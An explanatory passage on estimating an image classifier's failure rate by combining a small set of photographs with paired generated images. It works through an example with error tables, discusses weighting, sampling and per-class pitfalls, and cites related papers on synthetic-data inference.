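| | Wrong on photograph | Right on photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on generated image | 16 | 12 |
| Right on generated image | 4 | 68 |

The classifier fails on 20% of the photographs and 28% of their generated counterparts. It also fails on 30% of the generated images of 2,000 further scenes. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 30% + (20% − 0.5 × 28%) = 21%.

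| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images only | 30% | 1.0 |
| Photographs only (*λ* = 0) | 20% | 4.0 |
| Corrected, *λ* = 0.5 | 21% | 3.3 |
| Corrected, *λ* = 1 | 22% | 4.1 |

The generated images alone give the most precise estimate, but it is probably wrong by about 10 points. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that ignored the errors in the predictions missed the true value. With *λ* = 0.5, the 2,000 generated images improve precision as much as about 47 extra photographs would. With *λ* = 1, they don't improve it, because the correction adds as much noise as the extra images remove.

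The gain depends on pairing photographs with generated counterparts. If failures on the two were unrelated, the best *λ* would be 0 and the generated images would contribute nothing. They would also contribute nothing for a tester who compared 100 photographs with 2,000 generated images of unrelated scenes.

The photographed scenes must also be a random sample from the list. If the tester photographs only the scenes that are easy to reach, the method will correct the estimate towards the failure rate for those scenes. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies the method to a simpler case, in which all the inputs are of the same kind and most of the labels are machine-made. Someone with thousands of real but unlabelled snowy photographs should use that version, because it needs no generated images.

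A single correction for all classes can be badly wrong for some. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) studied programs that return a short list of possible classes and adjust its length so that it usually contains the right one. When the adjustment used only generated images, the lists for real photographs contained the right class 99.9% of the time for barracouta but 0.1% for admiral. ImageNet's admiral is a butterfly, so the generator may have drawn naval officers. Combining real and generated images raised the figure for admiral to 81.3%.

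When a tester has no photographs of a condition, the only guide is the real-synthetic gap for other conditions. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) develops this idea by calibrating the gap on earlier tasks for which real data exist. In a simple version, a tester who wants to know about sandstorms measures the gap for nine other conditions, such as rain, fog and snow. If the sandstorm gap is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, it has an 80% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the nine. That assumption is hard to defend if the tester has no sandstorm photographs because few exist. The generator probably had few to learn from too, so its sandstorms may be less realistic than its rain.
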